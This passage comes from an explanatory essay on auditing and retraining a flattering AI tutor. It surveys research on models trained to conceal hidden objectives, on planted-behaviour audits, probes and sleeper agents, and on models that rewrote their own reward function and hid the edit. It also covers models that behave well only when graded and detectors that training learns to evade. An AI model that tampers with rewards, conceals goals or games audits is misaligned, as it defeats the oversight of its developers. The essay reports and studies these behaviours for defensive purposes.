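3. The model trained to hide its objective under questioning. This also fitted the objective, because the documents claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in RLHF.

The five held-back biases help to distinguish a goal from a habit. A model with a habit of adding chocolate to recipes is unlikely to exploit a bias that training never rewarded, but a model that pursues reward models' approval should exploit it too. The replicated model exploited the held-back biases after preference training with DPO. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised worse, which fits what Blank and colleagues found for ordinary sycophancy.

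A developer can borrow this design. If the tutor flatters students about proofs, the developer could invent a preference, have the tutor read about it, and check whether the tutor exploits it. For example, the tutor might read that students at some school give top ratings to answers with a Latin motto. But the researchers built their model to have this goal and gave it a list of ways to pursue it. The experiment shows that people can sometimes find such a goal, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training creates one.

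Direct questions were not a good way to find the objective once the model had been trained to conceal it. Two indirect techniques worked better in the original study. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In third-person sampling, the auditor gives the model an unfinished text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and the model continues it with an explanation. Both techniques take the model out of the assistant role, the role in which it had learned to hide the objective.

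User persona sampling revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and third-person sampling in 11.4%. If samples are independent, the chance of at least one revealing sample in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

where $q$ is the rate per sample. An auditor would need about 250 user messages for a 95% chance of seeing one clue, but only about 25 third-person continuations. Even low rates are useful when sampling is cheap, though the auditor still has to recognise the clue among the other samples.

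In the replication, both techniques almost entirely failed after the concealment training, with 100 attempts each. For user persona sampling this may mean little, because at a true success rate of 1.2%, 100 attempts would produce no clues 30% of the time. For third-person sampling, 100 attempts producing no clues would be extremely unlikely at a rate of 11.4%, so the replicated model did seem to resist that technique better. An automated questioner also got almost no admissions from it, even when the researchers told the questioner the secret.

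The researchers then looked inside the replicated model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The original study had used an autoencoder trained specifically for its model, while the replication used a ready-made one. One of its features became active when the model exploited several different biases, and also on the documents that described them. This suggests that a single mechanism produced behaviours as different as quoting a country's population and telling people to vote. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the people who found it already knew what they were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

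### How often audits succeed

One model audited by four teams is too small a sample to show how reliable audits are, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models with planted behaviours. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model in 16 separate runs with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

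| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a tool that stages varied conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

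In the last three rows, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to think up the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Several of the planted behaviours resemble approval-seeking. The investigator reliably found models that flatter everyone because the flattery appeared in ordinary replies. Models that defer to users who are wrong were harder to identify. The investigator succeeded in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts, although Petri lowered the success rate overall.

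The most instructive case is a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate only susceptible users would be hard to expose for the same reason, so an audit of the tutor should include students with varied profiles.

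Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tutor that learned to flatter from rated conversations is closer to the hardest group in how it learned, though it may not have been trained to conceal anything.

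These rates could be too low for current audits, because stronger investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. They could also be too high, because ten guesses are generous and a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually in training. An investigator can also reach the wrong diagnosis from accurate observations. One model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy, although the summaries it read described the enthusiasm directly.

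### Activation directions for sycophancy

An auditor who already suspects sycophancy can look for it more directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) describes a common way to find a trait in them, which is to collect pairs of prompts that differ in the trait and average the difference in activations:

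$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, $x_i^{+}$ is a prompt that shows the trait and $x_i^{-}$ is its counterpart. The result, $v$, is an activation direction. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues called directions for character traits "persona vectors" and used them to monitor and control models.

An auditor can project a new activation $h$ onto the trait's direction $v$ to score how strongly the trait is present, using $h\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$. The auditor can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ while it writes, so that $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ steers the model towards the trait and a negative $\alpha$ steers it away. A high score shows only that the direction and the behaviour occur together, but if steering changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction can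 influence it.

How well the direction isolates sycophancy depends on the pairs used to compute it. Imagine a model with two activations, one for endorsing a false claim and one for warmth. If every flattering reply in the pairs is warm, at $(2,2)$, and every correction is cold, at $(0,0)$, the direction is $(2,2)$. Projected onto it, a flattering reply scores 2.8, a cold correction scores 0, and a kind correction at $(0,2)$ scores 1.4. The auditor would think the kind correction was half as sycophantic as the flattery. If both replies in every pair are warm, the direction is $(2,0)$ and the kind correction scores 0. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and no labels, so this confusion is much harder to notice.

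Successfully steering a model away from flattery doesn't prove that the auditor has found the cause. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two open models with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not derived from examples of sycophancy. The best of these lowered the models' scores for sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-built direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet the role directions pointed a very different way from the purpose-built one. A developer can therefore reduce flattery with more than one direction, and a direction that works need not correspond to what caused the flattery.

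Steering with the sceptic and judge directions caused no errors on a set of 16 facts, which is reassuring, but the set is very small. The researchers had to tune the steering strength for each task and did not test whether steering harmed the models' general abilities.

For an audit, activation directions are most useful for comparisons. A developer can measure the tutor's score along a direction for the same faulty proofs before and after preference training, or with and without a profile that describes the student as proud. An auditor can use a jump in the score to decide where to look, but can only determine from behavioural tests whether the model is pursuing approval or repeating a copied habit.

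### Why success on planted deception may not carry over

Most tests of these tools use models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, so that they know the right answer. Wen and colleagues checked whether tools that work on such a model also work on one that became misleading through training on a flawed reward.

Wen and colleagues started from a published probe built in much the same way as the directions above. It used the difference in activations between the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the AI was helpful. On a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to write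 misleading programs from training on the two easy tests. Replacing the simple probe with a small neural network didn't help, even with the best settings they found.

Probes may detect a sleeper agent because it switches between two ways of working, and the switch shows in its activations. A 7-billion-parameter model that has learned to write tangled programs may work the same way whether or not a program is correct, and its activations may not register the error. If so, the probe had no deception to find, and it failed as much because of the choice of target as because of the limits of probes. The developer still has the same problem, because the raters were still misled.

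Later evidence is more encouraging when the model does represent what it is doing. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal when models cheat for reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Cheating on a task may also leave a clearer signal than making a weak argument sound strong. A developer of a flattering tutor can't assume that either result applies and would have to test a probe on the tutor's own answers after trusted raters had labelled them.

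### The tools in late 2026

Some newer tools turn activations into text that an auditor can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

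Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. This matters for goal failures because a model that recognises a test may stop flattering until the test is over. Agents that could use the method also did better than the alternatives on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. However, the training rewards a description only for allowing reconstruction, not for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

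In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate network activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

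This is urgent partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

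A sensible audit in late 2026 would therefore use these tools to form suspicions, then test them against the model's behaviour. For instance, if a description of the tutor's activations mentioned a wish to please the student, the auditor would vary how pleased the student seemed and check whether the tutor's verdict on the proof changed.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Once an audit has found approval-seeking, it is worth training against even if the flattery itself does little harm, because the disposition may extend to worse behaviour. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) studied this danger by training models in a series of environments, each of which offered a way to cheat, and the cheating became more serious as the series went on.

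In the earliest environment, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. In the last, it had access to a version of its own training code and could rewrite the function that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained the model in this environment and only observed what it did.

Models that had learned to flatter went on to alter checklists without being trained to, and models that had learned to alter checklists sometimes rewrote their reward function. After the full training series, the model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also edited a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. That is at least 45 times lower, a difference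 that chance does not plausibly explain.

The researchers then retrained models not to flatter. Reward tampering and attempts to cover it up both fell substantially, although the retraining had targeted neither. This is the best reason to think that flattery and tampering shared a cause in these models. But the retrained models still tampered significantly more often than the model that had never been through the series, so removing flattery, the most visible symptom, had left part of the disposition in place. Adding ordinary training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

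The experiment leaves open whether the models were pursuing reward or had learned a looser lesson, that cheating was acceptable in exercises of this sort. The second reading is plausible because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models that they were in training, and gave them a private space to plan in. Anthropic did not claim that models in use at the time would behave this way. Under either reading, retraining should cover more than the behaviour that first attracted attention.

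### Training on corrections

The most direct form of targeted training is to show the model what it should have done. For the tutor, a developer could take sound proofs, plant an error in half of them, and have a capable model write a correction for each faulty proof and a confirmation for each sound one. The developer would then train the tutor on these responses. Because the developer planted the errors, they know which proofs are faulty without asking a rater.

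When half the proofs are wrong, checking the proof and pleasing the student no longer lead to the same answer. But a tutor that pursues approval could learn only that corrections win approval when the subject is a proof, and go on flattering students about their essays. The developer should therefore spread the corrections over several subjects and keep other subjects out of training so that the second audit can test them.

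### Inoculation prompting

Someone has to know the right answers to write correction data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a method for when the developer can't improve the training data. The developer keeps the flawed answers and adds to each training prompt an instruction asking for the flaw. After training, the developer leaves that instruction out when users talk to the model.

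It seems odd to ask a model for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the flaw, so training has less reason to change how the model behaves by default. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model imitates an answer that it would currently give with probability $p$. The push on the log-odds of that answer is proportional to

$$\frac{d\,\log p}{d\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}} = 1-p$$

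If the model would praise the student 30% of the time without any instruction, each training example of praise pushes it toward praising with a strength of 0.70. If an instruction raises the rate of praise to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, one-fourteenth as strong. The best instruction should then be the one that most strongly produces the flaw before training. Wichers and colleagues found this a useful but unreliable guide, with a correlation of 0.57 in their sycophancy experiment.

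That experiment reproduced the tutor's situation almost exactly. The researchers trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks if it is right. The user was always right, and the model learned to offer praise and then work through the solution. It also learned to confirm wrong answers. When the training prompts included a statement that the user's solution was correct, the trained model was usually less sycophantic, both on these problems and on different ones, but it was generally slightly worse at solving the original problems.

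The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less after training, but most left it at least as likely to confirm a wrong answer, even though praise and agreement had come from the same conversations. A developer who hasn't worked out which of the two the model has learned could easily inoculate against the wrong one.

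The method also has to be used during training. A developer who discovers the flattery later would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the new prompts, whereas correction data can be used to train the finished model further. Chen and colleagues have used an activation direction for a similar purpose. They steer the model towards the unwanted trait during training so that its weights have to change less to produce the trait.

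### What inoculation has achieved since

Wichers and colleagues tested only imitation of example answers and left reinforcement learning for later, but by November 2026 there was evidence on that too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an Anthropic study found that telling a model that reward hacking was acceptable almost eliminated the most blatant misaligned behaviour that otherwise followed from the hacking.

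These results are compatible, because a model can stop extending the habit to other situations while still exploiting the flaws in its reward. The tutor would then still flatter students wherever flattery earned reward, but it would not move on to anything like the altered checklists. To stop the flattery itself, a developer would still have to repair the ratings.

Researchers also disagree about why inoculation works. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of content, because the model then ties the behaviour to that prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English, performed poorly, so the content must matter as well. But if the model is partly learning to tie the behaviour to a cue, another cue could still bring it out.

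A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, found this. They trained models on insecure programs, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, and inoculated them with a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The finished models behaved well with no special instructions. A prompt telling them they were evil easily brought the malice back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

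This is a particular worry for sycophancy, because real users say things like the inoculating statement. A student who writes "I'm sure my solution is correct" nearly repeats the training prompt. When Wichers and colleagues told their trained models to behave as if the user were correct, the benefit of inoculation disappeared, and inoculated models were neither more sycophantic than ordinary ones nor measurably less so. A later proposal is to add a password to the training instruction and block that password in deployment, so that ordinary phrases are less likely to trigger sycophancy.

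### What a clean second audit shows

After targeted training, the developer repeats the audit. How much a clean result means depends first on the number of trials. If $n$ independent trials produce no flattery, the true rate in situations like those tested is probably below $3/n$, so 300 clean trials only suggest a rate below 1%. If flattery were as rare as reward tampering was in Anthropic's experiment, 500 trials would miss it about half the time, and the developer would need about 2,200 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

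How much a clean second audit shows also depends on how good the audit is at finding the disposition. Suppose the developer thinks the retraining is as likely to have worked as failed. If the second audit would catch a deferring model as often as *AuditBench*'s investigator did with chat alone, in 17 of 64 runs, a clean result lowers the chance that the disposition remains only from 50% to 42%. At the rate for Petri's transcripts, 41 of 64, the chance falls to 26%. These figures assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. They are also somewhat pessimistic, because the second audit is looking for something the first has already described.

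The developer can measure the audit's sensitivity by training a few copies of the tutor to flatter in different ways, mixing them with the retrained tutor, and giving them all to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors miss most of the copies trained to flatter, their failure to find flattery in the retrained tutor is weak evidence that it has gone. Wen and colleagues' result is a reason to include the original tutor as well, since auditors may be better at detecting planted flattery than flattery that developed in training.

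More trials don't help if the model behaves well only because it expects someone to check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warn that training against misbehaviour may change what a model believes the grader rewards without changing its preferences. Such a model would pass the second audit but could flatter again whenever it concluded that nobody was grading.

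Their own method, the one that gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, offers a way to test for this. In the fuller version, the invented documents also name a rival, such as the user or the company's leadership, who wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. For some feature $f$ of the model's answers, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{rival wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

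A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points. In one coding test, the gap was 33 points for an open OpenAI model and 86 for a copy that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The researchers also trained three models to be sycophantic, one to users, one to graders and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

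For the tutor, the developer would give the student and the grader conflicting preferences and measure the gap before and after retraining. If the tutor still sides with the student as strongly as before, retraining has changed its answers about proofs but not whose approval it seeks. If it now sides with the grader, the developer may have turned a flatterer into a reward-seeker, which will do very well on any test that resembles grading. Ideally, the tutor's verdict on a proof would follow neither party. But the researchers validated the method mainly on neutral choices of coding style and on models with planted dispositions, so a small gap is encouraging but not conclusive.

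Some evidence suggests that ordinary safety training leaves reward-seeking partly in place. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter who had examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 said the biggest question was how far later training undoes the tendency and how far it only masks it. The commenter thought it was "definitely not completely undone".

A careful second audit would therefore vary the cues as well as the questions. It would include students who insist that they are right, prompts that resemble any inoculating instruction, subjects that the corrections never covered, and conversations with no sign of a test. The developer should also keep some of these tests away from the people who design the retraining. If the tutor fails a test and the developer trains on it, a later pass shows only that the tutor has learned that test, so the next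 audit will need new tests.

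## Where the remedies work against one another, and the order to apply them

When a model has more than one fault, the remedies can interfere with one another. No longer using users' ratings protects the feedback from the model's influence but loses information that a better objective needs. Retraining on new ratings can stop the flattery that would have led an auditor to a learned goal. Overcorrection can also make the model argue with people who are right. Leaving retraining until last avoids some of these problems, because retraining can destroy evidence and the other steps mostly don't.

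### What only the user knows

The remedies for a channel failure take the rating away from the person in the conversation, because the model's replies may have influenced that person. But that person also knows things that nobody else does. A mathematician can tell that the tutor's correction is right, but not that the student has never seen its notation or has already tried the method it suggests. A developer repairing the objective needs this information to reward corrections that students can use.

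Suppose 30% of students can follow a correction only if it starts from a worked case such as $n = 40$, but the mathematicians who rate the AI tutor prefer corrections that start from the general principle. Every rating may be a fair judgement of the mathematics, yet the tutor learns to give everyone the general version, which those students can't follow. Votes from the students would have exposed the problem, but they would also have rewarded the tutor for praising them.

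These two effects are hard to separate in the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited. Among Chatbot Arena's users, who voted on replies to their own prompts, the preference for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People with something at stake may know better what they need, or they may be more eager to hear that they are right. The figures fit both explanations, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

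The best response is to ask users for facts instead of approval. Before the tutor answers, the student can say which course they are taking and what they have tried, so the tutor's reply can't influence those answers. Afterwards, the developer can give the student a similar proof to check without help. The result is better evidence than the answer to "Did this help?", because a flattered student will answer that question generously. An outside rater then uses these facts to score the tutor's reply. This method takes more of the users' time and shows raters more of their private information. It also misses some things users know that are matters of opinion, such as whether a correction felt humiliating.

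Another option is to let users veto a reply without letting their approval alone earn it a reward. In the stakeholder method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the simulated user has a veto, and so do the other people affected. In the first round of training, 84% of the replies that challenged the user and 85% of those that endorsed the user received at least one veto, so the vetoes did not simply favour criticism. But the method simulates the user from the prompt, so it can't recover anything the user left out. Real users could veto replies themselves, but if a student vetoed every correction, the tutor would have no corrections to learn from.

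### Users prefer the flattering model

Even a fully informed user may prefer a harmful reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the harm and the preference in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts about personal decisions and conflicts, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When other Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

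They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a critical model. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows, on a seven-point scale, how people who received flattery differed from those who received criticism.

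| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

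The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't separate how much flattery raised people's certainty from how much criticism lowered it. Most outcomes were intentions that people stated right after reading or chatting, and some may have faded by the next day. Neither limit affects the main point for a developer, which is that users gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends.

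If better ratings make the model less flattering, users will probably like it less and return to it less often. A company that judges the repair by satisfaction or usage will conclude that it failed, even though it worked, and may undo it. Delaying the ratings is less promising for advice about personal conflicts than for shopping advice, because someone who never apologises doesn't find out how the apology would have gone.

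Changing how the flattery is presented doesn't solve the problem either. The flattery influenced participants' judgement of the dispute about equally whether the tone was friendly or machine-like. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, but they did not test a way to do this.

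### The cost of training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026) that it is hard to remove a model's false agreement while keeping the warmth that users like. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without having anyone rate the models' answers.

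The researchers tested the models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all with known answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after training for warmth (percentage points) |
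|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Retraining itself was not the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests mostly did not reveal the damage. Only the smallest model scored lower, and only on one test. A developer who checked a warmer tutor on these tests would probably have released it.

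The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Some of the others may have softened the content as well as the tone. If so, the models learned partly from inaccurate examples, and the result is weaker evidence about the effect of warmth. The practical warning would still stand, because many developers would produce their training data in much the same way. The test messages also combine a factual question with a personal disclosure, which may be rare in ordinary use.

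Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of disagreement that is both kind and honest, but say it is an open question whether either would work. The sample guideline for the tutor takes the first approach by scoring correctness before manner. The developer should then judge the tutor by whether students go on to fix their proofs, and use satisfaction scores only to choose between versions that do equally well by that measure.

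### A detector used in training makes a weaker audit

A good flattery detector can be used as a penalty during training or as an independent check afterwards, but it is hard to use the same detector well for both. A model trained against the detector can learn whatever flattery the detector misses, like the agent that learned to tamper without triggering its detector. A clean score from that detector is then little evidence that the model doesn't flatter.

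The model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained to be neutral had a similar problem. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, labelled the replies used in training, and the share of replies to messages about harmful plans that it called neutral rose from 33% to 96%. Only judges that had played no part in the training detected that the model was still validating those users. GPT-5 mini's labels were accurate, since the replies did avoid taking an explicit side, but its score was no longer a good guide to whether the model flattered people.

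The same thing can happen to a detector that never enters training, if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a detector misses a flattering model 10% of the time, and a developer tries 20 retrained versions that all still flatter. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%$$

The developer then releases that version, believing that it is the one that worked.

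The remedy is to build at least two detectors, from different labels and preferably by different methods, and to use one of them only at the end. The training and test data also need to be separate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) retrained models on one set of trivia questions and tested internal probes on another, so that no fact appeared in both.

A developer who keeps a detector out of training gives up a signal that might have made the model better. But if only one detector is any good, it is usually more useful in the audit, because a good audit can expose a poor training signal, whereas user complaints may be the only way to discover the mistakes of a poor audit.

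### Repairing the reward can hide a learned goal

Suppose the tutor has learned to pursue approval, and the developer first collects ratings that reward corrections. The tutor stops praising bad proofs because corrections now earn approval. It still pursues approval, but the most obvious sign of this is gone. If the tutor used to flatter students in 40% of an auditor's test conversations, 50 conversations would almost certainly reveal the flattery. If it now flatters them in only 1%, perhaps when a student changes the subject to poetry, the auditor has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 conversations.

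Anthropic's experiment makes this plausible, since models retrained not to flatter still sometimes tampered with their reward. But the experiment did not compare audits of the same model before and after a repair to its ratings, so it isn't clear how much evidence such a repair usually removes.

There is still a good argument for retraining early, because flattery that persists after retraining on trusted ratings is one of the main signs of a goal failure. The developer can run this test on a copy and keep the original unchanged, since storing a model costs very little compared with training one.

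An audit of the original model can only show what that model was pursuing, and the retrained model may differ. But the audit gives the developer a list of situations to test on the retrained model, which is much better than searching from scratch.

### Models that contradict users who are right

Training against flattery can also produce a model that is too ready to disagree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this incorrect disagreement, and gives the example of a model that answers 5 when the user believes that 18 − 12 is 6. Many measures of sycophancy don't count it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main score counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that challenged every claim would get a perfect result. Their grader can, however, record wrongful pushback separately.

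In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would accept valid corrections on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models that were only told to think step by step accepted 61 to 75%, but they were poor at resisting false claims. The study gives no figure for the original models, so it doesn't show exactly how much the training reduced acceptance of valid corrections. Models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards reasoning steps that make the correct answer more certain, accepted 65 to 80% and resisted false claims better than models using the other methods.

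Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) give a clearer before-and-after comparison in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They distinguished between a model dropping a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason and a model correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. They trained four small models on examples of keeping an answer despite unexplained objections, and tested them on four datasets.

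The training made three of the models give way to objections less often on all four datasets, but on three of those datasets it also made them worse at using evidence in at least one test. The largest loss was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 3.1 8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often but also corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note 53.7 points less often. The training made the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, give way more often on every dataset, though it had rarely done so before.

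Adding examples of good updating helped. Llama 3.1 8B gave way 26.4 points less often on the same fact-checking task than before training, with almost no change in how it used reference notes. But seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset failed to improve on both counts. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same internal components, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

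Steering a model's activations can have the same side effect. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B away from agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, such as cats versus dogs, but it also fell by 20% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would have missed this second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Buchan therefore recommends presenting both sides of every topic.

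Instructions can cause a milder overcorrection. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced shifts from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one by up to 6.5 percentage points. In some cases, the instruction also made models express uncertainty about questions they had been answering correctly. A tutor with this problem might say it couldn't be sure about a sound proof, though it wouldn't call the proof wrong.

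A model should sometimes reconsider its answer even when the user objects without giving a reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such an objection can lead a model to correct its own mistakes if the model has room to reason before answering. Suppressing sycophancy can therefore also prevent useful corrections, and how much this matters depends partly on how long the model's replies can be.

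How much overcorrection matters depends on how often users are right. Suppose retraining cuts the tutor's praise for faulty proofs from 40% to 10%, but raises the rate at which it disputes sound ones from 2% to 12%. If a tenth of students' proofs are faulty, its overall error rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 5.8\% \ \text{before}, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.12 = 11.8\% \ \text{after}$$

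After retraining, the tutor flatters far less but is wrong twice as often. Retraining reduces total errors only if more than a quarter of the proofs are faulty. A developer might reasonably treat praise for a bad proof as the worse error, but would need to measure both kinds of error to make that choice.

The best protection is to train on both cases from the start. The experiment in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used every trivia question twice, once with a user who believed the wrong answer and once with a user who believed the right one. The experiment also included a comparison model trained on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random, which helps separate the effect of the correction from that of any further training.

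### An order of work

The order below follows from these conflicts. No experiment described here compared different orders, so the argument for this one is based on what a developer loses by doing a step too early or too late.

1. **Preserve the faulty model.** Save the model, its earlier checkpoints, the reward model, the ratings and the guidelines that raters followed. This comes first because it is cheap and because every later comparison depends on it. Without the old ratings, for example, the developer can't tell whether they taught the model to flatter.
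2. **Audit it.** The flattery is easiest to study while it is still common. The results also improve the next step. If the tutor flatters only students who seem proud of their work, the new ratings need to include prompts from such students.
3. **Repair the ratings and the channel together.** Neither repair makes up for the lack of the other, and fixing one at a time would mean paying for two rounds of ratings. Before collecting any, the developer should set aside some raters and at least one detector for the final test.
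4. **Retrain a copy.** If possible, start from a checkpoint that predates the fault, and include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Any targeted training against a learned goal also belongs here, since further training on the old ratings could teach the goal again.
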